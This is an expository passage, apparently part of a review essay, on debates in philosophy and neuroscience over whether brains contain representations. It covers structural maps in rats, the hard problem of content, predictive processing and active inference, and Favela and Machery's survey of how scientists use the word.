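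Lee and Calder describe accounts that also allow for error by distinguishing a map's target, which is what the map is for on a given occasion, from its content, which is the layout it shows. If a rat trained in one maze is put in another, the target of its map is the new maze, but the content is still the layout of the old one, so the map is inaccurate to the extent that the two differ. A drawback of these accounts is that similarity alone no longer determines content.

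Lee and Calder also discuss Facchin's argument that some receptors, with a few additions, can meet all four conditions. One reply is to look for a fifth condition, but nobody has proposed a convincing one. Another is to treat representation as a matter of degree, with rich maps at one end and simple detectors at the other. A third is to accept that these receptors are representations. Lee and Calder don't think this would be disastrous, because a single cell that fires at a stimulus would still not qualify. But it would mean giving up Ramsey's sharp line between receptors and representations.

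### Looking for maps in brains

The best evidence that brains contain structural representations comes from rats. Cells in the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, fire when the animal is in particular places, and Lee and Calder report that the cells' firing rates and the connections between them correspond to distances in the surroundings. Sometimes activity also sweeps through these cells in a sequence that seems to run ahead of the animal, along paths it might take. The philosophers Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Daniel Hutto warn that we do not yet know whether the brain uses these sweeps to stand in for routes. Lee and Calder agree that more evidence is needed, but reply that the warning does not show that the cells fail to work as a map.

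A dynamical explanation might be better even where a representational one is coherent. In a 2009 experiment by Stephen and colleagues, people saw connected gears and had to work out which way one of them would turn. At first they used a slow and demanding method, but with practice they discovered that they only had to count the gears, since neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions. The researchers used the mathematics of unstable systems to predict this change of method from the changing disorder in the participants' movements.

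The model extends the dynamical approach to a task that looks representation-hungry. But it predicts when people change their method, while explaining why counting gives the right answer seems to require a state that keeps track of the number. Lee and Calder think dynamical models can describe how groups of neurons carry structural representations, as in the network that holds eye position.

### The hard problem of content

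Even if rats do have such maps, Hutto and the philosopher Erik Myin would deny that the maps have content. In 2012 they posed what they call the "hard problem of content". They meant it for any scientific account of basic minds, which manage without language or shared practices such as those that settle what words mean. In their view, content appears only with such practices. Their argument has roughly this form:

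1. A state represents something only if it has content, which means that there is a way things have to be for the state to be true or accurate.
2. A state of a basic mind has content only if natural facts about it are enough to give it content. The candidates are what it covaries with, what it resembles in structure, and what evolution or learning has selected it to do.
3. Covariation is not enough, because going together with something is not being true or false of it.
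4. Structural similarity and selected functions are not enough either, even in combination with covariation.
5. Therefore no state of a basic mind has content, and none represents anything.

Premise 1 is close to what most philosophers require, though Slezak would reject it. Premise 3 is less controversial than its place in the debate suggests, because even Dretske held that a natural sign cannot be mistaken.

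Most of the disagreement concerns premise 4. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto argue that people can use one of two structurally similar things to make true or false claims about the other, but it does not follow that the first represents the second. Selected functions raise a similar doubt, since a heart can fail to perform its function of pumping blood without being false.

Lee and Calder answer that similarity has to be considered together with its role in behaviour. A rat finds the food when its map matches the maze and gets lost when it does not. Calling the map accurate or inaccurate describes this connection, just as it does for a tourist's map of the London Underground. If a critic insists that only people can give things content, Lee and Calder are willing to call what the rat has "schmontent" and carry on as before. That is a reasonable defence of the science, but it also suggests that Hutto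 and Myin could accept everything the science says about the rat and reject only the word.

### Shea's combination

In a 2018 book, the philosopher Nicholas Shea gave a more detailed reason to reject premise 4. His account has two parts. The first is a task function, an outcome that a system reliably produces in varied circumstances and whose history explains why the system produces it. That history can involve natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival. The second is a relation between inner states and the world that the system can exploit, either a correlation or a structural correspondence. A state's content comes from the relation that explains how the system achieves its task function.

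In the corridor, the rat's task function is to reach water and food. Its connections match both the corridor and the brothers' ages, but only the match with the corridor explains how it reaches the water, so their content concerns the corridor. The same method applies to receptors. The frog's cells correlate with dark spots on its retina and with flies, and the correlation with flies explains how the frog feeds itself. When a pellet sets the cells off, the frog misrepresents it as a fly, which explains why it snaps and gets nothing to eat.

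Shea argues that an internal state gets its content from a function together with the relation that explains it, and that neither is enough alone. This excludes the heart, which has a function but does not pump by exploiting a correlation between its inner states and something else. Hutto and Myin can still object that Shea has identified conditions for successful behaviour, not conditions for truth. Shea's case rests on the notion of content explaining why behaviour succeeds when inner states are correct and fails when they are not.

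### Rupert on what science may stipulate

Rupert's *Representation and Mental Representation* (2018) defends causal theories of content, which start from covariation. He builds on Dretske, who wanted to explain how content could make any difference to behaviour. An opera singer's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the word she sings has nothing to do with it. Similarly, a pattern of neural firing seems to move an arm through its physical properties alone.

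Dretske answered by distinguishing the cause that sets off a movement from the cause that explains why a state controls that movement. The farmer's brain state occurs when a cow is present, but also when a horse is present on a dark night. In the past, fetching the milking stool when this state occurred worked because a cow was there, so the farmer learned to respond to the state by fetching the stool rather than a saddle. Because the link with cows gave the state its control over this behaviour, the state has the function of indicating cows, and the farmer is mistaken when a horse sets it off.

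Rupert sets three conditions for a receptor to be a mental representation. It must belong to a system whose interacting parts explain intelligent behaviour. It must help guide behaviour towards the things that the causal theory assigns as its content. And it must have this role because of distinctively cognitive processes, such as learning that adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors. The flytrap's trigger doesn't meet these conditions, while an edge detector may well do so. Rupert takes no position on whether the flytrap represents anything in some broader sense.

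Rupert also rejects the standard by which Hutto and Myin judge premises 3 and 4. They wrote that "bits of the world do not indicate other bits of the world." Rupert replies that a scientist may define indication mathematically, as Dretske did, and then test whether a theory that uses it explains behaviour. On this view, nobody can establish premise 4 by reflecting on the ordinary meaning of "true". But the test may not settle the dispute, because if the theory succeeds, Hutto and Myin can attribute its success to covariation and learning, and Ramsey could ask again whether the states functioned as representations.

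### Egan's gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan rejects premise 2, and can do so without denying premises 3 and 4. In her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), she argues that content is a gloss rather than a natural property that a state has by itself. On her view, a gloss is a description of a mechanism, and scientists choose it because it helps explain what the mechanism does for the organism. The theory itself specifies the mathematical function that the mechanism computes.

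Suppose someone is reaching for a cup that is 30 centimetres to the right of a fixed point and 40 ahead of it, and their hand is 10 to the right and 25 ahead. A mechanism in the brain might subtract the second pair of numbers from the first, giving 20 and 15, which is how far the hand has to move. For Egan, the theory is that the mechanism subtracts pairs of numbers, and the gloss is that one pair stands for the cup's position and the other for the hand's. The gloss explains why subtraction is useful for reaching, but the mechanism would still be subtracting if its inputs came from somewhere else.

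The gloss can vary with what someone wants to explain. A biologist interested in what frogs eat may say that the frog's cells represent flies, while a scientist studying how the retina works may say that they represent small moving spots. Neither has to be wrong. Egan agrees with Harvey that what a state is said to represent depends partly on who is describing it, but she still regards the inner vehicles and the computation as real.

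Hutto and Myin could accept much of Egan's account, since it leaves no content in the frog apart from our descriptions. Stich's 1983 view, that psychology can keep the symbols and leave out their meaning, is close to hers, except that she thinks the meaning is useful in explanation. A problem raised by Ramsey's adder also applies to her account. A pattern of firing stands for the number 30 only under some rule for reading patterns as numbers, and under other rules the same mechanism would compute something else. The reason for preferring the rule that makes it subtract seems to be that subtracting gets the hand to the cup, and Shea derives content from the same sort of fact.

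## Predictive processing as a proposed settlement

Egan and Shea tried to settle the dispute with a better account of content. Clark had already hoped to settle it with predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses and the body, and works to reduce the difference between its predictions and those signals. In *Predicting Peace*, Clark argued that the inner states in this theory are so unlike the ones people had been arguing about that both sides should abandon their "stale old debates".

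### Correcting an estimate

Sensory signals are ambiguous. A patch of red may come from a jacket, a car or a traffic light, as Constant, Clark and Friston (2021) point out in *Representation Wars*. The brain has to work backwards from the signal to its likely cause, and according to predictive processing it does so using a generative model of how causes produce signals. Facchin's *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism* (2021) describes such a model as a mapping from things such as carrots to the orange images they are likely to produce on the retina. The brain compares the predicted image with the actual one and changes its estimate of the cause until the two match.

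The model usually has several layers. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below it, and the lowest predicts the sensory signal. The mismatch, or prediction error, travels back up. Clark thinks that higher layers therefore come to track larger and slower patterns, such as a street full of shops and people, a weather front or an election.

How far an error shifts an estimate depends on precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, a measure of how widely the errors usually spread. Suppose someone crossing a dark kitchen expects the table to be 100 centimetres away, and a glimpse of its edge suggests 120. If such expectations have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, their variance is 100 and their precision 0.01. If glimpses have a standard deviation of 5, their variance is 25 and their precision 0.04. The best combined estimate, if both kinds of error follow a bell curve, is

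100 + (0.04 / (0.01 + 0.04)) × (120 − 100) = 116.

In worse light the glimpse might have a standard deviation of 20 and a precision of 0.0025. The estimate would then move by just 4 centimetres, to 104.

A network can reach 116 without doing this division if the two errors pull the estimate in opposite directions. At 100, only the glimpse pulls, with strength 0.04 × 20 = 0.8. If a pull of 1 moves the estimate by 10 centimetres, the estimate becomes 108. The glimpse now pulls upwards with 0.04 × 12 = 0.48 and the expectation pulls downwards with 0.01 × 8 = 0.08, so the estimate moves another 4 centimetres, to 112. It then moves to 114 and 115 and settles at 116, where the pulls are equal. The model in *An Active Inference Model of Covert and Overt Visual Attention* (2025) updates both its estimates and its actions in gradual steps of this general kind.

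Action can also reduce the error. If the person steps 20 centimetres forward, the table will be 100 centimetres away, as predicted. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed this idea and called it active inference. On his account, a movement starts with a prediction of the sensations that will come from the muscles and joints, and spinal reflexes then make the prediction come true.

Markos Valaris asked why, on this view, hungry people don't simply predict that their stomachs will stay empty. He was commenting on Clark's blog post *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing*, written to introduce a 2016 book. Clark answered that specific errors need specific remedies. If blood sugar is too low, the body has to raise it, and lowering the prediction would not help. Some predictions therefore reflect what the organism needs more than what is likely to happen.

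### Why both camps could claim it

Representationalists saw in the theory an inner model whose structure matches the way the world produces sensory signals, which is close to a map in the head. Enactivists, who hold that an animal's own activity shapes the world it perceives, could point to the theory's claim that the same signal can lead to different perceptions in animals with different histories. They could also point to its claim that animals choose through their movements which signals they receive. Clark made this connection in *Predicting Peace*, using the classic 1991 statement of enactivism by Francisco Varela and two colleagues. In the theory, a good model is one that helps the organism stay alive, and the simplest such model is the best. In the blog post, Clark gave the example of gannets, which dive for fish and fold their wings just before they hit the water. They time this by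 how fast the image of the surface expands, a cue that only a moving animal has.

Clark nevertheless kept the word "representation" and applied it to the compressed descriptions that each layer learns of the activity below it. He admitted that it might be impossible to put their contents into ordinary words, since they mix estimates of the world with estimates of reliability and guidance for action. But he did not see how to give his account without a generative model. Without one, he wrote, only a picture of complicated loops through brain, body and world would remain, and it would not explain how learning can uncover the structure of the world.

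Clark did not persuade some of the people he hoped to win over. Jelle Bruineberg and Julian Kiverstein replied under the blog post that prediction error is only a measure of how badly the brain's activity and the surroundings are out of step. Bruineberg compared the two to pendulum clocks on a wobbly table, which come to swing together although neither calculates an error. Clark agreed that organisms often manage in this way, and gave the example of a wind-up toy car that avoids falling off his desk. When its front wheels drop over the edge, a sideways wheel touches the surface and drives the car away, without any prediction. But Clark thought that human brains do compute errors, and cited a 2010 brain-imaging study by Egner, Monti and Summerfield of how the visual cortex responds to faces. A model that added expectation and surprise together fitted the responses better than one in which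 cells only detect features.

The study is good evidence that expectations affect the visual cortex, but it did not compare representational and non-representational accounts of those expectations. Kiverstein said he did not dispute such data but wanted to describe them in other terms.

### Williams and Downey draw opposite conclusions

In 2017, Williams defended Clark's proposed settlement against three kinds of objection to internal representations. The first is that inner states do not function as representations. Williams replied that a generative model does, because it resembles what it models, as a map does. The second is that science has no place for content. Williams replied that sceptics have mostly attacked symbols that resemble words, with meanings that combine into true or false sentences, and that a map does not need these. The third is that brains evolved to control action,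 not to copy the world. Williams accepted much of this. On his reading of predictive processing, the contents of representations depend on the organism, and the representations serve practical success.

The last reply seems right. A cyclist's map shows hills and a driver's map shows motorways. Each leaves out what its users do not need, but both are still maps. The reply about content is less complete, because Hutto and Myin doubt that resemblance can give content even to a map in a rat's brain.

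Adrian Downey agreed in 2018 that predictive processing should end the dispute, but thought it should be settled in favour of the anti-representationalists. Building on arguments by the philosopher Nico Orlandi, he argued that because prediction and error signals pass only between neighbouring layers, they look like the causal relays that Ramsey refused to call representations. He treated prior expectations as biases and compared them to the pump in his garden fountain, which keeps most of the water in the lower bowl without representing anything. On this view, the expectation of 100 centimetres in the dark kitchen merely pulls the estimate 4 centimetres below the reading.

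Orlandi made an exception for the resulting estimate, 116, because it concerns a table outside the body, could occur even if the table were absent, and helps the person plan. Downey rejected the exception, arguing that it assumes the mind is confined to the brain. That assumption does not seem necessary, since Clark has long argued that minds can extend beyond the head and still accepts inner representations.

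Downey concluded that scientists may need to talk of representations to use the theory, but can treat them as a useful fiction, just as astronomers can speak of sunrise without thinking that the sun goes round the Earth. Facchin reports that representationalists reply that they never claimed the separate signals were representations. For them, the whole generative model is the representation, and the expectations and errors are only parts of it.

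### Facchin's robot cricket

Facchin took up this reply by looking for representations in a complete generative model small enough to inspect. He used conditions from representationalists' own accounts of predictive processing. A representation must have a definite content that concerns something in the world, not merely the state of a sensor. It must get this content from a structural similarity that the system exploits to perform its function. Its content must also at least fit the numbers that the system computes with.

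The model was part of a robot that the roboticist Bovet built to imitate a female cricket. She turns towards a male's song, but turning makes the scene sweep across her eyes, which would normally trigger a reflex that turns her back. Studies suggest that her nervous system predicts the sweep and so suppresses the reflex. In the robot, a light replaced the song. Its network had one part each for hearing, vision, the motors and the battery. Whenever a change in one part occurred together with a certain state in another, the network strengthened a connection between them, so it learned to predict the state of each part from changes in the others. The predicted state of the motor part directly drove the wheels.

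During training, the battery level rose every time the robot reached the source of the "song". Bovet then set the predicted battery level higher than the actual one. The error spread through the network and activated the sensations and movements that had accompanied a rising battery level, so the robot headed for the source. Bovet also added noise to the motor part, which caused sudden turns. If he cut the connection between the motors and vision, the network could not predict the sweeping scene, so the reflex kept turning the robot back, and it zigzagged and often failed to arrive. With the connection in place, it arrived smoothly.

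The network therefore predicts and corrects errors through action, but Facchin argues that nothing in it meets the conditions. Bovet described what each group of units did in terms of sensors and motors, for example as matching the brightness of the camera's pixels, and wrote that the robots had no purpose. On that description, the units' activity could only represent states of the sensors and motors. The connections fail because the same ones store everything the network has learned, so they do not match their targets part by part, as a map does. If one connection were allowed to match several things, Facchin adds, its content would be "this or that", and it could hardly ever be wrong.

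The argument about activity relies heavily on Bovet's own description of the robot. If he had said that the robot was supposed to reach the song, the same units might have passed. A real cricket does not depend on a designer's description, because reaching males helped its ancestors reproduce. The argument about connections is more likely to apply to brains, which also seem to store many memories in the same connections. Facchin's dissertation, *The metaphysics of Predictive Processing* (2022), extended the verdict to other architectures.

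### Two ways to stop at a red light

Constant, Clark and Friston tried to settle the dispute using the mathematics of active inference. They counted a process as representational if it is about something else and can succeed or fail with respect to that thing. They argued that the same model can contain some processes that meet these conditions and others that do not.

Suppose a pedestrian at a crossing sees a red patch, and has the following expectations. The numbers are only illustrative.

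| Cause of the patch | Probability beforehand | Probability of such a patch, given the cause | Product | Probability after seeing the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Car | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Jacket | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The last column is each product divided by their total, 0.40. This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. A brain would have to add up products for an almost unlimited number of causes, so active inference replaces the sum with a gradual search. It starts with rough probabilities Q and changes them so as to reduce a quantity called free energy:

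F = sum of Q(s) × ln(Q(s) / P(s, o)).

Here s is the cause, o is the observation and P(s, o) is the product in the table. If Q starts at the probabilities in the second column, F is about 1.70. It falls to its minimum of about 0.92 when Q reaches the probabilities in the last column.

To choose between walking and stopping, the pedestrian's brain then has to predict the state of the street that would follow each action and what she would see. This calculation uses one table that links states of the world to observations and another that links actions to the states that follow. Constant and colleagues regard this pathway as representational because its probabilities are about hidden causes and can be right or wrong.

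People also stop at a red light on an empty street at four in the morning. Constant and colleagues call this a deontic action, meaning that a cue triggers it because it is what people in one's culture do. Their model uses a single table to link observations directly to actions. If a pedestrian stops and walks equally often, and sees red on 90 per cent of the occasions when she stops and 10 per cent of those when she walks, Bayes' rule gives a 0.9 probability of stopping when she sees red. The calculation has no term for a traffic light, a car or any other cause. The argument for coexistence rests on the formal point that one pathway from seeing to acting includes estimates of the hidden state of the world, while the other skips them.

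An obvious objection is that the pedestrian must first work out whether her habit fits the situation, which would bring the rich model back. Constant and colleagues answered with the example of table tennis. While play goes as expected, the lower layers deal with the prediction errors, and only real surprises reach the higher layers, so the player needs no inner supervisor. Constant and colleagues accepted that people acquire such habits through representational learning, and they did not know what in the brain might carry out the direct pathway.

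### Whether the mathematics decides

The missing term shows that the direct pathway does without one kind of estimate, but the pathway could still contain representations. On Millikan's account, an inner state that red produces and that makes the pedestrian stop could be about whatever makes stopping the right thing to do, much as the beaver's splash is about danger. Hutto and Myin could deny that the 0.90 for the traffic light has any content. Each camp can therefore accept all the equations and still reject half of the settlement.

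The claim that the probabilities can be right or wrong also has a weakness. Constant and colleagues explain that a low free energy makes Q agree with what follows from the system's own model, which need not agree with the world. If the red patch is a balloon, which is not in the table, the search still ends at 0.90 for a traffic light. This result is perfect by the standard of free energy but wrong about the street. The mismatch that the mathematics measures is therefore not the kind of misrepresentation that most philosophers require.

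The mathematics also applies to things that few people would credit with a mind. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, gave an active inference account of Watt's governor. In response to such cases, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, distinguished being a model from having one. An outside observer can treat the governor as a model of its surroundings, but the governor does not have a model that it uses to draw inferences. Seth and his colleagues think that brains may well have one, and that we are justified in saying so if the hypothesis leads to new, testable predictions. Such predictions are a better test than the form of the equations. They add that the distinction between being and having a model is a matter of degree.

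Friston had been more cautious shortly before his paper with Constant and Clark. In *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020) wrote that the issue "cannot merely be decided by appeal to formal frameworks" and considered several philosophical readings of the same mathematics. In *Modelling ourselves*, Pezzulo and Sims (2021) traced the conflicting readings to unstated assumptions about what counts as a representation. In *Living models or life modelled?*, Van Es (2020) argued that the models are tools used by scientists, not by the organisms they study.

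The same question arises in two more recent papers. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) explains that probabilities in this field describe what an observer knows, and treats the brain as a store of beliefs. That starting point already assumes an answer to van Es. *Recursive Gaussian Processes and the Bayesian Brain* (2026) revives a 2012 argument by Matteo Colombo and Peggy Seriès that experiments on perception support Bayesian models only as tools for prediction, because other procedures can produce the same behaviour. In the dark kitchen, someone who had learned to go four-fifths of the way from the expected distance to the glimpsed one would also arrive at 116, without any state that carries a precision.

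According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), a non-representational version of predictive processing avoids the charge that it assumes the representation it is meant to explain, but it no longer addresses the traditional question of how mental states can be about anything. The paper attributes this version to Clark, who had told a reader of his blog post that he did not mean to reject internal representations.

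## What scientists mean by "representation" and why they still disagree

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what scientists mean when they call a brain state a representation, but before 2017 hardly anyone had asked the scientists. That year Oscar Vilarroya questioned researchers who study place cells, which fire when a rat is in a particular location, and others who look for patterns in brain scans. He used their replies to list properties that a neural representation seems to need. Favela and Machery surveyed a wider range of researchers in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023).

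### Four invented experiments

Favela and Machery studied what people mean by "representation" using a method from linguistics instead of asking for definitions. In this method, people apply a word to realistic cases and the researcher infers what they take it to mean. Favela and Machery sent 14,338 emails and also advertised online, and 736 people completed the survey. They then excluded some groups, including people who could not say what the study had been about, and analysed only neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. Judging from the reported statistics, about 520 people remained.

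Each participant read about four fictional experiments in which part of a brain responds to pictures of faces. After each one, they rated six descriptions of the brain activity from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), with 4 for "neither agree nor disagree". Three descriptions treat the activity as standing for something (it "represents", "is about" or "identifies" the faces), and two are purely causal (it "responds to" or "processes" them). The sixth is that it "carries information about" them.

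Favela and Machery registered their hypotheses in advance. They counted a difference as significant only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than once in 200 times, a threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05.

| Study | What varied | Result for "represents" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The activity came from a single neuron or from a whole area, the fusiform face area | Little or no difference |
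| 2 | The area responded only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists agreed more if it responded only to faces, but neuroscientists showed no significant difference |
| 3 | The area's response merely went with faces, or also fed into a wider network for recognising them | No difference detected |
| 4 | Nothing varied: an area that responds to faces responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that it misrepresented the house |

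In the first three studies, neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity represented the faces. They more readily accepted the causal descriptions and the statement that the activity "carries information about" the faces. Ratings of whether it represented the faces clustered around the middle, so the average of 4 did not come from an even split between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Yet when the survey asked "Does cognition involve representations?", a large majority in all three professions answered yes.

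Favela and Machery correctly predicted that scientists would care about selectivity but not about scale or use. They wrongly predicted that scientists would treat all six descriptions alike and be willing to speak of misrepresentation. In their *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*, they concluded that the concept is unclear and confused, using each word in a special sense. They call it unclear because scientists who apply it commit themselves to very little about a representation's size, causes or use, and confused because one word covers both representations and natural signs.

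Study 3 bears most directly on the older dispute, because Harvey, Millikan and Bechtel all thought that a representation needs a user. The result suggests that scientists do not require one. But the fusiform face area is famous for its role in recognising faces, so participants may have assumed that the brain uses its response even when the description mentioned only a correlation. Favela and Machery also inferred from Study 2 that psychologists treat selectivity as a necessary condition, but a shift in average agreement shows only that selectivity makes psychologists more willing to call something a representation.

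### What a neutral answer means

A neutral rating may mean that the concept is vague, or that a short description of an experiment gives too little information to judge. One reader of the précis suggested that scientists might want to know much more about what a brain area does before saying that it has made a mistake. Favela and Machery accepted that their data could not exclude this, but thought that responding to a house was clearly not the area's function.

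The answers to the yes-or-no question are also hard to interpret. Someone can be sure that cognition involves representations but unsure whether a particular patch of cortex contains one. Harvey welcomed the survey in a comment under the précis but thought that the large majority might disagree among themselves. Some scientists use representations to explain things, as physicists use billiard balls to illustrate the behaviour of particles, while others think that representations are what needs explaining, and both groups would answer yes. He also noticed that the survey did not obviously include anyone from AI.

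Richmond (2023), in a commentary in the same journal, accepted that scientists are unsure which brain activity to call a representation, but denied that they must therefore abandon or change the concept. Researchers who study disinformation borrow the concept of a virus, and others model traffic jams with the equations for fluids. If someone asked the traffic researchers to rate the statement "The traffic is a fluid", their answers would not show how useful the equations are. A concept can supply models and questions without determining what falls under it.

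This is a good reason not to conclude from the ratings alone that "representation" is useless. However, traffic researchers don't believe that traffic really is a fluid, whereas most of the respondents said that cognition really involves representations. Anyone who claims this needs at least a rough idea of what would count as a representation.

Baker's *Commentary on Favela and Machery* focused on the notion of function in Study 3, where an area has a function if it contributes causally to a larger system. Unlike this notion, Millikan's evolutionary notion of function allows for mistakes. Baker proposed two more versions of the study, one in which the area belongs to a small process found in a single species, and one in which it belongs to a large, evolutionarily old process. If scientists spoke of representation more readily in the second version, that would suggest evolutionary purpose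 matters to them.

In *Reply to Ben Baker*, Favela and Machery doubted that mentioning evolution would change the results, but agreed that this was an empirical question. They also agreed that we should not take neuroscientists literally when they say that brain states represent something, such as value. This is in tension with the charge of confusion, because if neuroscientists do not mean "represent" literally, those who refused to say that the area misrepresented a house may have understood their own usage quite well.

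### The exchange of 2025

In 2023 Favela and Machery discussed reforming the concept of representation and eliminating it, without choosing between them. Their 2025 article, *The concept of representation in the brain sciences*, gave more weight to the idea that the concept's lack of clarity is useful. They compared "representation" with "gene", which molecular and behavioural biologists can use to communicate partly because neither group insists on a strict definition.

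Frances Egan, Rosa Cao and John Krakauer published responses, and Middlebrooks (2025) brought them together with Favela and Machery on the podcast Brain Inspired, in the episode *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* There, Machery described the suggestion as more of a gambit than a full answer, and Favela said he would still prefer to get rid of the word "representation".

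Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, objected most strongly. In *Where did real representations go*, he called this tolerance of imprecision a sad fate for such a deep and important concept. He has no doubt that people have mental representations, and said that a week on a neurology ward would convince anyone, because diseases such as Alzheimer's take those representations away. He complains that neuroscientists use the same word for neurons whose firing merely correlates with something.

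Krakauer said that people who write about the stretch reflex, which Charles Sherrington studied and in which a muscle contracts when something stretches it, seldom say that the sensors in the muscle represent its position, even though the sensors' activity correlates with it. But when neuroscientists find the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex during a task that requires thought, he said, they call it a representation. Machery replied that a computer could test this claim by counting how often the word appears in papers on different parts of the nervous system. The test would be useful, because so far the claim rests on Krakauer's experience of how his colleagues talk.

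Cao, who moved from neuroscience to philosophy, agreed with most of this but would let neuroscientists keep the word. She thinks it does harm only when someone switches from one sense to another, for example when a philosopher reads that neuroscientists have found representations in the brain and concludes that science has explained how thoughts can be about things. Krakauer answered that using the word in two senses does confuse people, and that his own students had told him so.

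Egan, who regards content as a gloss on a mechanism, denies that neuroscientists are confused. She thinks they have a causal or informational notion in mind and use the language of representation to connect it with what they want to explain, such as how an animal manages to catch a fly and why it sometimes fails. Researchers who study digestion do not need this language, because nobody expects the stomach's output to be a rational response to its input.

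Machery used the survey against Egan, arguing that if "represents" meant only "responds to", people would have rated the two terms alike, and they did not. Krakauer replied that people who suddenly have to choose between the words may notice a distinction that they ignore at work. The survey cannot settle this, because every participant rated all six descriptions. A version in which each person saw only one description would be a better test of Egan's view.

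### One word for several jobs

One possible reason researchers haven't agreed on a definition is that different fields need the word for different purposes. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) was a collaboration between philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, including Cao and Richmond. It describes three levels at which researchers think about representation.

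At Level 1, an internal state represents anything it carries information about. By this definition, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and the activity in any layer of an artificial neural network represents the network's input. This lets computer scientists compare the mathematical properties of different representations without first arguing over what counts as one. But it also means that a representation can't be wrong. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side of an object, even though their visual system carries just as much information about the object as before.

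At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals, or in a format that the system could use. Suppose a brain cell multiplies the signals from two other cells, A and B, by fixed weights, adds the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. If A fires only for faces, the cell can easily detect a face. But suppose each face makes exactly one of A and B fire, sometimes one and sometimes the other, while a house makes both fire or neither. A and B together still carry complete information about whether the picture shows a face, but no choice of weights will let the third cell use it. To detect every face, the cell must fire when either A or B is active alone, so each weight must exceed the threshold. The threshold cannot be below zero, because the cell must stay silent when A and B are both silent. The two weights together must then exceed the threshold too, so the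 cell will also fire for houses that activate both.

Researchers often test whether information is in a usable format by checking whether a weighted sum of the recorded activity is enough to read it out. The retina fails this test for the identity of objects, although all the information is there. But the test assumes that the part of the system using the information is simple, and a more complex one could read out more. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which represents its contents only to people who have the key.

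At Level 3, the system must actually use the state. When a person judges the overall direction of a field of moving dots, many cells carry information about direction, but perhaps only some of them affect the judgement. Experimenters test this kind of question by interfering with the brain. Electrical stimulation of the fusiform face area makes people see something like a face, and damage to it can impair face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. Even when researchers know that a system uses a state, they can still disagree about what the state is about, as they long have over the frog's cells.

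A neuroscientist who has read out faces from an area's activity and another who has stimulated the area could therefore both write that it represents faces, on very different evidence. The levels also help interpret Study 4. If an electrical outlet that looks like a face activates the face area, then at Level 1 the area represents "face or outlet" and has made no mistake, as in the puzzle about the farmer's cow. The response is an error only if we assume that the area's task is to find people. Scientists who saw no error in the response to a house may have been thinking at Level 1, though in that case they should also have readily agreed that the area represents faces, and on average they did not.

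The collaboration is some evidence for this explanation, since Baker and colleagues thought that perhaps no single concept would suit everyone, even among themselves. The survey is evidence against a simple version of it, because psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers gave similar ratings. Favela and Machery concluded that the concept had not specialised by discipline. The differences may be between narrower groups, which the sample was too small to compare. On the podcast, Cao guessed that people who came to neuroscience from computer science use the word more loosely than others. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that the concept in AI differs from the one in cognitive science with regard to content, misrepresentation and use. If so, the survey left out AI researchers, the group most likely to differ.

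### Research that goes on without a definition

Scientists can usually work without agreeing on a definition. Favela and Machery acknowledged that few scientific concepts have definitions, and that geneticists and virologists made progress without defining their central terms.

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, go further and argue that nobody can remove the ambiguity yet. Cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light, which is why you see patches of light when you press on your closed eyes. Scientists say these cells represent light, not pressure, because only their response to light belongs to the explanation of vision. Nobody knows yet what an explanation of memory or decision-making will look like, or whether it will refer to single cells, whole networks or processes that unfold over time, so scientists cannot yet say which responses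 will belong to it.

A critical reader asked how scientists would recognise success if they do not know what they are looking for. A theory of how monkeys judge the direction of moving dots succeeds if it predicts their judgements, including after an experimenter has interfered with their brains, whether or not anyone has defined "representation". The reader also objected that no number of correlations will show what a brain state means. This objection is harder to answer, because it is the same doubt that Hutto and Myin raise about content in general.

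Working without a definition of representation may cause problems. When people think about concepts, the brain areas for movement and perception sometimes become active. Some researchers think this activity is part of how the brain represents the concepts, while others think it merely accompanies them. Favela and Machery thought this controversy was unlikely to end without a clearer notion of representation. But much of it is about causes, which researchers can study without a definition. If disrupting the movement areas made people worse at understanding certain concepts, for example, the activity would do more than accompany them. Researchers would need a definition only if they still disagreed after such experiments.

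### A noun that hides a relation

Zahnoun's explanation is that ordinary language lets us talk about a relation as if it were a thing. If someone says that a bell represents a full bus, we naturally ask to whom. The noun "representation" makes it easy to leave out both the user and what is represented, and to look for an object inside the head. Favela and Machery quote phrases from recent neuroscience, such as "low-dimensional representation", where it is hard to tell what represents what. Paul Middlebrooks, the neuroscientist who hosted the podcast, said that his colleagues often use the word for the shape of the neural activity they have measured, that is, for the vehicle alone.

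Krakauer and Machery disagreed on the podcast about much the same point. Krakauer held that representing is something people do when they consciously use a representation, so a memory that nobody is recalling is only information that the brain can turn into a representation, just as a computer contains no document until someone opens it. Machery replied that a map of Paris buried in a garden, where no one will ever use it again, is still a map of Paris. Cao agreed with Machery about the computer, and argued that a stored memory, which is in a standard format that the brain can retrieve, is much closer to a representation than unstructured information is.

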